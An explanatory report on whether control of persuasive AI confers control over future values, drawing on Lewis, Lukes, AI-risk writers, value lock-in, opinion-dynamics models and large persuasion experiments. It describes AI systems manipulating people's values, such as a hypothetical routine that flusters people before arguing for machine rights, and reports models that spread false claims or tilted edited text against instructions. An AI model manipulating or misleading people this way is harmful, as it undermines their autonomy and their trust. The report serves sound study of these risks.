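# Control of persuasive AI as control over future values

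## What does it mean to say that control of persuasion is control of future values?

Persuasive AI is artificial intelligence that changes what people think or want by talking or writing to them. Any conversational system can do this to some degree. A chatbot, for example, may persuade a customer to buy something or a voter to change their mind. People have always influenced one another through preaching, schooling, advertising and propaganda, but an operator can use an AI system to hold millions of conversations at once and use the results of all of them to improve later ones. Several writers on AI fear that if such systems become much better at persuasion than people are, whoever directs them will have a large say in what later generations care about. The phrase "control of persuasion is control of future values" is shorthand for that fear.

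A woman is deciding how to care for her father, who can no longer live alone. She thinks the nearest care home is short of staff. This is a belief, and an inspection report could prove her wrong. She favours a tax to pay for home carers and would rate the idea eight out of ten in a poll. This kind of rating is an attitude. She also holds that children ought to look after their parents, however much they must give up and whether or not anyone thanks them. This is a value, something a person treats as worth wanting or doing for its own sake.

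Beliefs, attitudes and values can change separately. A chatbot that shows her the inspection report changes a belief. If it convinces her that the tax money would never reach the carers, it changes her attitude to the tax but not the value behind it, since she now opposes the tax for the same reason she once supported it, her father's sake. Her values change only if she comes to think that grown children owe their parents nothing. Many of her attitudes would then change too, including some on matters nobody has yet raised with her. Most persuasion experiments measure attitudes, so their results are at best indirect evidence about values.

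Persuasive capacity is the ability to change what many people believe or value through AI systems that communicate with them. The controller is whoever determines what such a system argues for. The same model could argue equally well for or against a tax, depending on its instructions. The controller may be the company that developed the model, a business that deploys it, a state or an ordinary user. In the extreme case, the controller is the system itself, if it has acquired aims that nobody intended.

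### The argument in steps

Written out as premises, the worry runs as follows. Each step depends on the answer to the question in italics after it.

1. AI systems can change what people value, and can do so across whole populations. *How far can AI systems change what people value?*
2. Some parties have much more of this capacity than others. *Would it help if many parties held persuasive AI instead of a few?*
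3. The parties that have it choose what the systems argue for. *Who decides what a persuasive AI system argues for?*
4. The values that people acquire in this way persist, or become fixed. *Could values spread by persuasion become permanent?*
5. Therefore the holders of the capacity shape the values of the long run. This step also needs a mechanism that leads from success with individuals to a change in what a society values. *How could an advantage in persuasion decide which values spread?*

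The argument requires all four premises to be true, so it is more fragile than it looks when each premise is considered separately. Someone who gives each premise a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a chance of about 24 per cent.

The outcome also depends on which premise fails. If the second fails, rival persuaders might roughly cancel each other out. If the third fails, values could still change a great deal, but nobody would control the change. For example, a company that trains its chatbot to please customers might shift their values in a direction it never chose and does not notice. This is better called value drift, a gradual change in prevailing values that nobody chose as a whole. If the fourth alone fails, controllers have influence only while they keep persuading.

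The five steps do not imply that the outcome would be bad. Parents, teachers and campaigners against slavery all set out to change other people's values. Someone who objects to a controller doing the same needs a view about which means are acceptable (*When is changing someone's values persuasion, and when is it manipulation?*). Acting on the objection also requires a way to tell persuasion from manipulation in practice (*Can the line between persuasion and manipulation be measured and enforced?*).

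### Lewis: power over nature as power over people

Most of the argument is older than AI. The literary scholar and novelist C. S. Lewis (1943) made it in *The Abolition of Man* by examining a stock phrase of his day, "Man's conquest of Nature". He asked who holds the power that an aeroplane, a wireless set or a contraceptive gives. A passenger who buys a flight is no more powerful than before, because the people who own or license the aeroplane can refuse to carry her. People are also targets of bombs from the aeroplane and propaganda from the wireless. Contraception lets people now alive decide which later people will exist. Lewis argued that what is called humanity's power over nature is therefore a power that some people exercise over others, with nature as the instrument. He thought this would remain true even if better morals cured the abuses of that power. Public ownership would move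 the power into other hands, and even a world state would leave a government with power over its people.

Lewis then extended his argument across generations. Each generation shapes its successors and also resists its predecessors by altering what it inherited. While the means of shaping people are weak, no generation dominates the others. But if one age gains the power "to make its descendants what it pleases", everyone born afterwards is weaker, however good their machines, because someone has already decided what they will want to do with them. Lewis expected a small minority within that age to make the decision, and imagined a few hundred people ruling billions. He called them the Conditioners, and he expected them to use eugenics, conditioning before birth, and "education and propaganda based on a perfect applied psychology".

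Lewis knew that educators had always tried to mould the young, but he expected two things to change. First, the Conditioners would have much more power and meet little resistance. Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no taste for poetry, but Lewis thought the obstinacy of real mothers, nurses and children had saved the human race from such schemes. Second, the Conditioners would not consider themselves bound by the morality that earlier teachers had shared with their pupils. Lewis called this morality the Tao and thought it objective and broadly common to all cultures. Having explained away duty and goodness as products of conditioning, the Conditioners would have only their own impulses to guide them in choosing which conscience to produce.

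The point about power holds up better than the point about morality, and it does not depend on Lewis's prediction that the Conditioners would sink to serving their own pleasure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who reads Lewis alongside recent writing on AI, finds the book often sloppy as philosophy and complains that Lewis never properly faces the possibility that no objective moral law exists. But he finds it worryingly plausible that one age could use AI to gain a lasting hold on the values of all later ones. He adds that democracy would only partly help, because even if everyone now alive took part in the choice, they would be far outnumbered by the people who would live with it.

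Lewis assumed a perfect applied psychology without offering evidence that anyone could develop one. He did cite past educational plans that achieved little, but that history is evidence against the first premise as things stood in 1943.

### Lukes: power over what people want

A generation later the political theorist Steven Lukes (1974), in *Power*, asked what it takes for one person to have power over another. The political scientist Robert Dahl had looked for power in open disputes, studying decisions in New Haven about redevelopment, schools and nominations, and counting whose proposals succeeded. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that powerful people also keep awkward issues from being decided, for instance by denying a grievance a hearing. Lukes thought both approaches were incomplete because they looked for a clash, open or suppressed, between things people already wanted,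 when a powerful person may have shaped those wants. He called this the third dimension of power, and suggested that its supreme exercise is "to get another or others to have the desires you want them to have".

He wrote that this doesn't require the total thought control of *Brave New World*. The mass media, ordinary upbringing and control of information each do part of it. The absence of complaint therefore proves little. People may accept their place because they agree with the arrangement, or because someone has made sure they can't imagine another.

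It is hard for an observer to tell which. In a later encyclopedia entry, Lukes (2012) described this difficulty without claiming to resolve it, and included a sharp challenge from James Scott. Scott had studied slavery, serfdom, prison camps and other forms of harsh domination, and concluded that subordinate people mostly do not absorb the values of those above them, but pretend to consent in public while voicing dissent in private. Likewise, a population that repeats its controller's values to a chatbot or a pollster may not hold them.

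Lukes also left open whether rational persuasion, influence by reasons that a person can examine and reject, is a form of power. He answered yes, because the persuader causes someone to think or do what she otherwise would not, but also no, because she accepts the reasons for herself, so the reasons seem responsible for the change rather than the persuader. He saw no way to resolve this. The question has practical importance for persuasive AI, because a controller could in principle confine a system to sound arguments and still decide which ones a billion people hear. Each listener would judge freely, but the controller would still set the overall direction in which their views changed.

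In Lukes's scheme, one party exercises power over another by affecting her in a way contrary to her interests, so a well-meaning controller might claim to be serving people's real interests by improving their values. Lukes considered two replies. The first is that the power relation ends once people recognise that the change was good for them, though he warned that this could look like a licence for paternalist tyranny. The second is that people have a real interest in their own autonomy, so control over their objections can never be in their interest. AI makes the first reply look worse than it did in 1974, because a persuader able to change people's values could presumably also make them believe the change was good for them.

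### The worry about AI

Writers on AI risk arrived at the idea by thinking about software. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to online discussions of the subject, imagined a system that would let anyone enter a conclusion, including a moral one, and a target audience, and would return the most convincing arguments for it. Once such a system existed, he wrote, nobody could join a discussion without "risking their object-level values being hijacked". Object-level values are the things a person directly cares about. He labelled this speculation. Elsewhere he listed several non-standard ways in which AI could end in disaster, including a related scenario in which AI-driven propaganda leaves everyone effectively insane.

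*AI takeover without AGI or agency?*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, starts from these remarks and develops them at greater length. The post was online by May 2021 on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, when really good chatbots were still only a forecast. Kokotajlo used "persuasion tools" to cover software that tests and targets messages, feeds that select people's news, chatbots, and "coaches" that advise a human persuader during a conversation. He noted that weak versions of most of these already existed, and argued that even modest improvements would matter. He thought a coach that made requests 30 per cent more likely to succeed would be a big deal. He also thought it unrealistic to expect every ideology to have equally good tools, which might have preserved the balance between them. He therefore expected fewer and stronger ideologies.

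The post drew two objections. Kokotajlo quoted a writer called Benquo, who asked whether most people already live in Wei Dai's world. Perhaps they learned long ago to distrust clever arguments and to judge speakers by whether they seem to be on their side. If so, better arguments might achieve less than expected. Kokotajlo granted that this is partly true and has been for millennia.

A commenter on the post doubted that the problem was about AI. The commenter argued that any change in the conditions of debate, including better education, alters which values people find easiest to adopt, and that what matters is how fast persuasion improves relative to the other skills that shape the future. Kokotajlo agreed with much of this, but replied that persuasion tools favour whichever ideologies control the technology platforms. He added that he had meant beliefs as well as values, and that reality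 corrects beliefs more readily. This is a good reason to treat values as the harder case. Visiting a care home may correct a false belief about it, but won't correct the view that parents deserve nothing.

Kokotajlo gave 5 per cent credence to the idea that persuasion tools matter more than AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them. He expected slow progress, improving defences and some worsening of public reasoning, though not a massive one. Much of his concern was that a society that reasons worse would also handle its other problems worse, including AI.

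Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote a fuller report in late 2021 that drew heavily on ideas from fellow researcher Carl Shulman, though she noted that he did not necessarily share its views. She judged the threat "maybe 10x smaller" than the standard scenarios of alignment failure, but still large enough to justify work on it if tractable remedies existed. She thought people had probably overstated the effects of persuasion through existing social media, and that those who raised earlier alarms about declining public reasoning had mostly been wrong. She was more worried about AI companions and assistants that people talk to for months.

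Kokotajlo's figure is a probability that one problem outranks another, while Barnes's is a ratio between the sizes of two problems. Neither is based on a model or on data about persuasive AI, which hardly existed when they wrote. The figures show that a few well-informed people at the time thought the issue was worth investigating but probably not the main danger.

### What it would mean for values to become fixed

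Shulman later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which defines the strongest form of the fourth premise, global value lock-in. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset of those possibilities, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will adopt a value outside it. Permanent lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends, but the paper also counts shorter lock-in if it lasts at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how valuable the long-run future is. "Unlikely" refers to the odds that an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like this one.

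Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defined lock-in by whether key aspects of a civilisation are almost impossible to change. Applying this definition requires saying who is able to change them, which Finnveden and his co-authors found hard to do for beings built to dislike certain changes. Persuasion raises the same difficulty with ordinary people. If an AI system thoroughly persuades someone to adopt a value, nothing prevents her from giving it up, but she does not want to. A definition based on probability covers her case, which one based on ability may miss.

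Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that their definition of lock-in groups a ruler who rashly imposes his current opinions with a society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it is still willing to. The term is therefore neutral about whether a given lock-in is good, and they think people might reasonably want to make some things last, such as basic human rights.

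Their definition also concerns only powerful actors. Most of a population could still disagree about values after a lock-in, as long as the disagreement never reached anyone with power. A controller seeking lock-in could therefore ignore most people and persuade a few hundred officials, or win over enough of the public to put its own side in office and keep it there.

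## How could an advantage in persuasion decide which values spread?

A chatbot that talks one woman out of the view that children owe their parents care has changed one person's values. Whether her new view is common fifty years later depends partly on whether she keeps it and how closely her children learn it from her, if they learn it at all. Kokotajlo and Barnes both picture this process as something like natural selection among ideologies, the bundles of beliefs and values that people take up and pass on together. On this picture, a controller doesn't need to convert everyone directly, as long as the values it promotes gain adherents faster than the alternatives for long enough.

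### From one convert to a population

The process starts with converting people. Human persuaders improve slowly because each meets few people and seldom learns what became of them. Kokotajlo imagined software that could learn from millions of conversations and find routines that no person would discover. In his example, the system flusters people of a certain type with a philosophical puzzle, soothes them, changes the subject, and presents an argument for machine rights a week later. Half of the people it flusters go along with the argument, compared with a tenth without the routine. He made up these figures. Experiments on real systems are covered in *How far can AI systems change what people value?*

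Conversion achieves little if the converts soon leave. Kokotajlo thought many people would use persuasion tools on themselves, to become more faithful to an ideology they already held. Barnes's examples included a virtual preacher that helps a believer keep her faith and a bot that coaches its user in being anti-racist. She expected fear to strengthen the effect, because parents who think a stranger's AI could convert their children have a reason to let the children talk only to approved systems. The motive already exists in a mild form. Barnes cited 2016 figures showing that about a quarter of people in Britain, and about 40 per cent in the United States, would be unhappy if their child married someone from the opposing political party. A reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested that the number of ideologies might stay roughly constant while each became harder to leave. Kokotajlo, who had predicted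 fewer ideologies, conceded that he had perhaps been wrong to stress the number.

A value must also survive copying. As an illustration, if a tenet has a 95 per cent chance of passing unaltered from one generation to the next, its chance of surviving 20 handovers intact is about 36 per cent. If the chance at each handover is 99.9 per cent, the figure rises to 98 per cent. Parents and teachers add their own interpretations to what they teach, whereas an AI tutor could give every child the same lesson for as long as someone keeps it running. Without accurate copying, the value that spreads may not be the one the AI's controller chose. Kokotajlo expected central control of the tools to mean fewer splinter groups.

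Barnes added a final stage, selection, which can happen without anyone planning it. She wrote that people generally want to secure their own ideology and impose it on others, and that ideologies that encourage this tend to grow. This tendency has been limited because ideas succeed partly by being true and partly by luck, and because people pass them on inexactly. Highly effective persuasion would weaken both limits, so an ideology's success would depend more on how hard its adherents push it.

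This kind of selection would also act on those who control persuasive AI. A government that believes citizens should make up their own minds will use its tools less than one that believes in converting them, so it will shape fewer people. Even if each controller freely chose what to promote, the most widespread values could still be those of the most zealous controllers, regardless of the values' other merits.

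### How a small lead accumulates

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much a modest advantage could achieve. Everyone in a population holds one of two values. Over one period, 100 holders of the first value become 102, counting those who keep it and those they recruit or raise, while 100 holders of the second remain 100. The odds that a person holds the first value, meaning the ratio of its holders to holders of the second, therefore rise by a factor of 1.02.

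If the odds that a person holds a value rise by a factor of 1 + *s* each period, the value takes ln 81 / ln(1 + *s*) periods to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of people. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10 per cent and 9 to 1 at 90 per cent, so they must grow 81-fold.

| Advantage per period (*s*) | Periods to go from 10% to 90% | If a period is a month | If a period is a 25-year generation |
|---|---|---|---|
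| 0.02 | about 222 | about 18 years | about 5,500 years |
| 0.10 | about 46 | just under 4 years | about 1,150 years |
| 0.30 | about 17 | about 17 months | about 420 years |

Kokotajlo called a tool that gives ideas a 10 per cent higher replication rate "a big deal". The middle row supports him if the advantage lasts and the periods are short. Values that pass from parent to child change over generations, but those that people absorb from an assistant they consult every day might change much faster. AI could therefore speed up the process even if it did not change *s*.

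In the model, unequal access matters more than how persuasive the tools are in general, because the odds depend only on the ratio between the two sides' growth factors. If both sides acquire tools that double their growth factors, the odds change exactly as they would have without the tools. Kokotajlo expected unequal access to reinforce itself, since large ideologies have more money and data to build tools with, and the tools improve with use. In the model, *s* would then rise as the leading value spreads.

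Persuasive AI could also narrow a gap between sides, because who gains from a new tool depends on who was short of persuaders before. Barnes thought that universities, journalism and large technology companies in the United States employ people who are more left-leaning and less religious than the average American, which leaves the other side short of talent to make its case. AI systems could supply some of that talent.

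The general level of persuasiveness still matters in one respect, because it magnifies any lead. Kokotajlo's coach, for example, makes a request 30 per cent more likely to succeed. Suppose each adherent on either side normally recruits 0.02 newcomers per period, and the coach raises this to 0.026 for one side. The odds then grow by a factor of only 1.026/1.02, or about 1.006, each period, and moving from 10 to 90 per cent takes around 750 periods. If everyone recruits ten times as effectively, the rates are 0.2 and 0.26, and the same move takes about 90 periods. A 30 per cent better persuader is therefore far from the bottom row of the table unless persuasion is most of what determines who holds a value.

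The model's weakest assumption is that *s* stays constant. People who are easy to convert presumably convert first, so the advantage should shrink as the value spreads. The losing side may also copy the tool or learn to resist it.

### Sources that never change their minds

A second illustration keeps the losing side in business. Give everyone a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly they hold a value. Each period, people move to a mix of three things: the population's average score, with a weight of 0.96; a fixed source that always argues for 1, with a weight of 0.03; and another that always argues for 0, with a weight of 0.01. If the average is *x*, next period's average is

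0.96*x* + 0.03 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.

The average settles at 0.03/0.04, or 0.75, from any starting point, so the people who began at 0.9 and those who began at 0.1 have no lasting influence on it. Half the remaining gap closes about every 17 periods. Doubling both weights leaves the final average at 0.75 and roughly halves the time needed to approach it. Removing the source at 0 sends everyone to 1, even if the remaining source has a tiny weight.

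The same equation can also describe the share of people, *x*, who hold a value. Suppose that each period 3 per cent of non-holders adopt the value and 1 per cent of holders give it up. With this three-to-one advantage, the share again settles at 75 per cent, because the opposing source keeps winning people back. In the first model, by contrast, any lasting lead eventually takes over the whole population. Here, a controller who wants the remaining 25 per cent has to silence the other source, for example by censorship.

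Mathematicians and economists have studied such sources for years, calling them stubborn agents. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) defines a stubborn agent as one whose opinion stays the same whatever others think. In the basic model it covers, people repeatedly average the opinions around them, and if stubborn agents can reach everyone else, their opinions alone determine everyone's final opinions. A person midway between two stubborn neighbours ends up with an opinion halfway between theirs. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) shows that in a version set up as a game, everyone's final opinion is likewise a weighted mix of the stubborn agents' starting opinions, and the starting opinions of the others have no effect.

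When there is only one stubborn agent, everybody converges to that agent's opinion. *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2019) proves that this holds even when people see only one another's random yes-or-no actions, whose odds reflect their opinions. The single stubborn agent represents a persuasion monopoly. Whether several competing persuaders would be a remedy is a separate question (*Would it help if many parties held persuasive AI instead of a few?*).

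Real opinion is less stable than an average. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) models people who meet in random pairs, one pair at a time, and move part of the way towards each other's view. Some agents are stubborn and never change their views; they represent media sources, political parties and opinion leaders. When the stubborn agents disagree, everyone else's opinions keep fluctuating and never reach a consensus. Suppose one person hears equally often from a source at 0 and a source at 1, and each time moves halfway towards the source she hears. Her opinion wanders over the entire range, though its long-run average is one half. The sources' relative reach determines that average, but we can infer little from it about what she thinks on a given day.

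Acemoglu and colleagues also explain why starting opinions vanish. In a special case of their model, people adopt the view of whoever they meet. Someone's present opinion therefore came from the person she last met, who got it from the person he had last met before that, and so on. Given enough time, every chain ends at a stubborn agent, because by then only stubborn agents hold an opinion they didn't get from someone else.

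A source's position in a social network can matter as much as how forcefully it speaks. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018) describes earlier work on placing agents to gain the most influence, including a measure of how far one person could shift the average opinion by changing her own. Whoever controls a persuasive AI could use such a measure to choose whom to persuade first. In the paper's model, people also become more stubborn over time. If real people do too, an early persuader has an advantage that a later, better one may not overcome.

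### When people hold on to their original values

The second illustration gave no weight to what people originally believed, which is hard to accept for values. Now suppose that everyone also puts a weight of 0.04 on their own original score, that these scores average 0.2, and that the weight on the population average falls to 0.92. The long-run average is then

(0.04 × 0.2 + 0.03 × 1 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.08 = 0.475.

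A weight of 4 per cent on the original values cuts the result from 0.75 to 0.475 because it acts again every period. The general strength of persuasion now affects where the average settles as well as how fast it gets there. If both sources become ten times as strong, with weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the average settles at 0.70 and the original values have little effect. A population with some loyalty to its own values can therefore withstand weak persuaders on both sides but lose those values to strong ones.

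Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, analysed a model of this form, with AI as the fixed source. They studied AI that edits what people say to each other, like the feature LinkedIn used to offer for improving a post. They had language models from five families edit posts and arguments that people had written on 13 contested topics. The models still shifted the stance of the text when told to preserve its original meaning. In the post-editing test, Google's Gemma 3 moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against".

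A small tilt can grow as it passes from person to person. In the linear version of their model, the editor pulls each expressed opinion slightly towards a point that the editing leaves unchanged. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare its effect to that of an invisible neighbour whom everyone listens to and who never changes position. If λ is the weight people put on their original opinion, and 1 − *m* the strength of the pull, then the final shift in average opinion equals the shift from a single edit multiplied by

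(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)).

This holds when everyone is equally stubborn and people influence one another evenly. The illustration above fits the formula, with λ = 0.04, 1 − *m* ≈ 0.042 and an unchanged point of 0.75. One round of editing would move the average by 2.3 points out of 100. The multiplier is 12, so the total shift is 27.5 points, from 0.2 to 0.475.

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the effect without the simplifying assumptions by running simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users. In their main comparison, 60 per cent of users let Gemma edit everything they posted. Average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The simulated AI had the most effect when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

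The tilt in the edited posts was found in an experiment, but the amplification comes from a simulation in which people never discount a post because an AI has polished it. The amplification also depends heavily on λ. With λ = 0.3, the multiplier can't exceed 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, however weak the pull is. No one has measured λ for values, but people's views of their duty to their parents are presumably more firmly rooted than their views on the minimum wage. If so, amplification would be weaker for values than for attitudes.

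The effect of distrust in these models also depends on which source people distrust. If they halve the weight they give both fixed sources in the first version of the illustration, the average still ends at 0.75, only later. If they reduce only the stronger source's weight, from 0.03 to 0.01, it ends at 0.5. The tendency Benquo describes, to judge speakers by whose side they seem to be on, would therefore reduce a lead only if listeners could tell which system had it and whom that system was working for.

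### Why a ruler might prefer a divided public

All of this assumes that a controller wants as many converts as possible. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) asked what distribution of public opinion a governing elite would choose if changing opinion took resources, and reached a less obvious answer.

In the simplest version, one elite governs under majority rule. Each period, circumstances determine which of two policies it wants. It wants policy 1 with probability π, independently of what it wanted before. It can enact a policy only if at least half the public supports it, and doing so brings a benefit *H*. The elite can shift public support. The resources this takes depend only on the size of the shift and rise faster than the shift does, so winning over a small group is much easier than converting a society. The elite's motives may be generous or selfish.

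Public opinion persists, so today's opinion is the starting point for tomorrow's campaign. An elite that may change its mind therefore wants a public it can sway in either direction at low cost. An evenly split public is the cheapest to sway, because a small shift produces a majority for either policy. Kunievsky proves that a single elite always leaves opinion where it is or moves it towards an even split. He calls this the polarization pull, defining polarization as distance from unanimity. The less persuasion costs, the further the elite moves opinion in each step. The pull is also stronger when the elite is more patient or the stakes are higher.

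In the second version, two elites take turns in office and always want opposite policies. An evenly split public now helps the successor, so the elite in office may prefer what Kunievsky calls a semi-lock, a majority just large enough that the rival would find it too hard to overturn.

Another invented example shows the difference. Suppose there are two periods, *H* is 1, a shift of *d* costs 25*d*², both policies are equally likely to be wanted, and the elite values next period at 0.9 of this one. At the start, 60 per cent of people support the policy the elite wants now. An elite that will still be in office next period reduces support to about 57 per cent, which keeps its majority and makes a later change of direction less costly. An elite about to hand over to a rival instead raises support to 70 per cent. That majority is safe because the rival would not find a shift of more than 20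 points worth the cost. Raising support this far costs the elite 0.25 and brings an expected benefit worth 0.45.

Cheaper persuasion can lead the elite either to build a larger safe majority or to give up on one, depending on how far the cost falls. If it falls from 36*d*² to 25*d*², the safe majority rises from 67 to 70 per cent and the elite still finds it worth building. If it falls to 6.25*d*², the rival could afford to overturn any majority below 90 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent would cost the elite 0.56, more than the benefit, so it gives up on a safe majority. Below 4*d*², the rival could afford to overturn even a unanimous public. Kunievsky's own simulations over 600 periods show a similar pattern, in which cohesive majorities can last when persuasion is expensive. When it is very cheap, opinion converges on an even split because no majority deters the other side.

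Kunievsky models support for policies, which this report calls an attitude, and the elites in his model do not care what people believe as long as they can govern. A controller with a creed to spread would behave differently, because an elite that never changes its mind (π = 1) has no reason to divide the public once it has a majority. The model is therefore a better guide to rulers who want freedom to change policy than to those who want to spread a creed. It does show that a large advantage in persuasion need not make a society's values more uniform.

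### Do the most attractive values win anyway?

In Kunievsky's model, moving opinion ten points costs the same in either direction, whatever people are being asked to accept. The two illustrations above make the same assumption. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and the commenter who doubted that Kokotajlo's problem was about AI, disputed it. He called the values that people are most easily persuaded to adopt "attractive". If attractiveness is the main factor in which values people adopt, then much the same values will spread whoever owns the best tools.

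Christiano gave two reasons to expect this. First, a new technology changes the conditions of debate, but the values that do best afterwards should resemble those that did best just before, so most of them will already be common. Second, competition should bring in any that are missing, because in a conflict where one side's gain is the other's loss, at least one side would benefit if a given person moved towards more attractive values, and that side has a reason to push her there. He concluded that a controller could not spread arbitrary content. In his example, anyone trying to convert people to maximising the number of paperclips, a standard AI safety example of a pointless goal, would be at a huge disadvantage against people promoting ordinary human values.

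Kokotajlo agreed about the paperclips but disputed both reasons. He replied that attractive values need time to appear and spread, and that technology may be changing conditions too fast for them to do so. Society might never catch up, and he thought it might already have fallen behind. He also pointed out that very few conflicts are purely zero-sum. Both sides might be worse off if the population adopted the most attractive values, in which case neither would want to bring that about. This second reply is weaker than the first, because two rivals who would both prefer that nobody spread a highly contagious ideology may still spread it if each expects the other to.

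Christiano's objection limits what a controller can do with an advantage in persuasion, but it does not remove the advantage. In the first of the two illustrative models, a value's growth depends on its attractiveness multiplied by the quality of the tools behind it. A controller whose tools are 10 per cent better can therefore spread a value that is up to about 9 per cent less attractive than its rival. Valuing paperclips is far too unattractive to spread this way. But people have found very different values attractive at different times, including filial duty, national glory, religious obedience and individual freedom. A modest lead could decide which of two nearly equally attractive values a society settles on, and the society would be very different depending on the result.

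Attractive values may also be bad ones. Christiano described the usual hope that deliberation makes thoughtful versions of people's present values more attractive than random alternatives. He took Kokotajlo's worry to be that this might stop being true when conditions change. Kokotajlo went further and said it was unclear why anyone should expect attractive values to be good even when conditions stay the same. Christiano accepted that if technology affects which values are attractive, people have no particular reason to be content with the values that the default course of technology favours. They would have reason to care which technologies arrive and in what order, even if no one were steering the outcome.

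## How far can AI systems change what people value?

A persuader's strength was an assumption in the previous section's models. Researchers have now measured that strength for attitudes in large experiments. There is much less evidence on values, and most of it concerns moral judgements about particular cases. These judgements lie somewhere between attitudes and values.

### AI against human persuaders

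*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting data. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The researchers measured each persuader's effect as the difference from a comparison group that chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics.

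The human persuaders had unusual advantages. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited back roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm were hired at £140 an hour. The top performer in each of these groups won £1,000.

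| Human persuaders | Their effect (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. No individual debater or online worker had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

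Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. Kokotajlo's made-up figures were a half and a tenth, which is close for the AI but too low for the human persuaders. Supporting a proposal here meant crossing the middle of a rating scale, which is a much smaller step than taking up a cause.

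In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassing firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI system increased it by about 21 pence. This shows that AI persuasion can affect what people do as well as what they say, at least when little is at stake.

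### Why the AI systems did better

The AI systems' advantage over human debaters seems to come mostly from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. This finding is a correlation, and longer replies differ in other ways too, but it agrees with earlier experiments.

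*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, randomly varying the instructions the models received. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that appeal more directly to people's values did worse than the instruction to be as persuasive as possible. These were moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral outlook, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and an exchange of personal experiences. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

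Training mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be equal in size but trained differently after the initial stage, differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect, slightly more than the 3.2 points the 2025 study projected from a hundredfold increase in the computing power used in training. The researchers also built a small, working version of the learning process that Kokotajlo had imagined. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn, the persuading system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to move the listener most. This method raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 to about 9 points, roughly the level of a much larger commercial model, but added well under a point to the commercial models.

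More persuasive systems were often less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 81 per cent of the systems' claims were accurate overall. When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it produced more falsehoods and was no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether the listener felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

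If the advantage comes from the number of factual claims, it should be greatest where facts bear directly on the conclusion. Claims about public spending are directly relevant to a tax for home carers, but hardly at all to whether grown children owe their parents care. Facts can still weaken a value indirectly. A daughter might feel less obliged to care for her father if she became convinced that parents are happier when professionals look after them, but she could also accept this and still think she owed him care. The results on policies therefore probably overstate how much a similar conversation would change someone's values.

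### What remains after months

In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the 2026 experiments. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the three policy experiments rated the same proposals again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. The follow-up was not preregistered, but it used the same analysis as the original experiments.

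Strikingly, a 14-minute chat had a measurable effect up to ten months later. This persistence makes it less likely that participants had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear. But a controller who gets only one conversation with each person gains very little lasting influence. In the previous section's terms, conversion is fairly strong but retention is poor.

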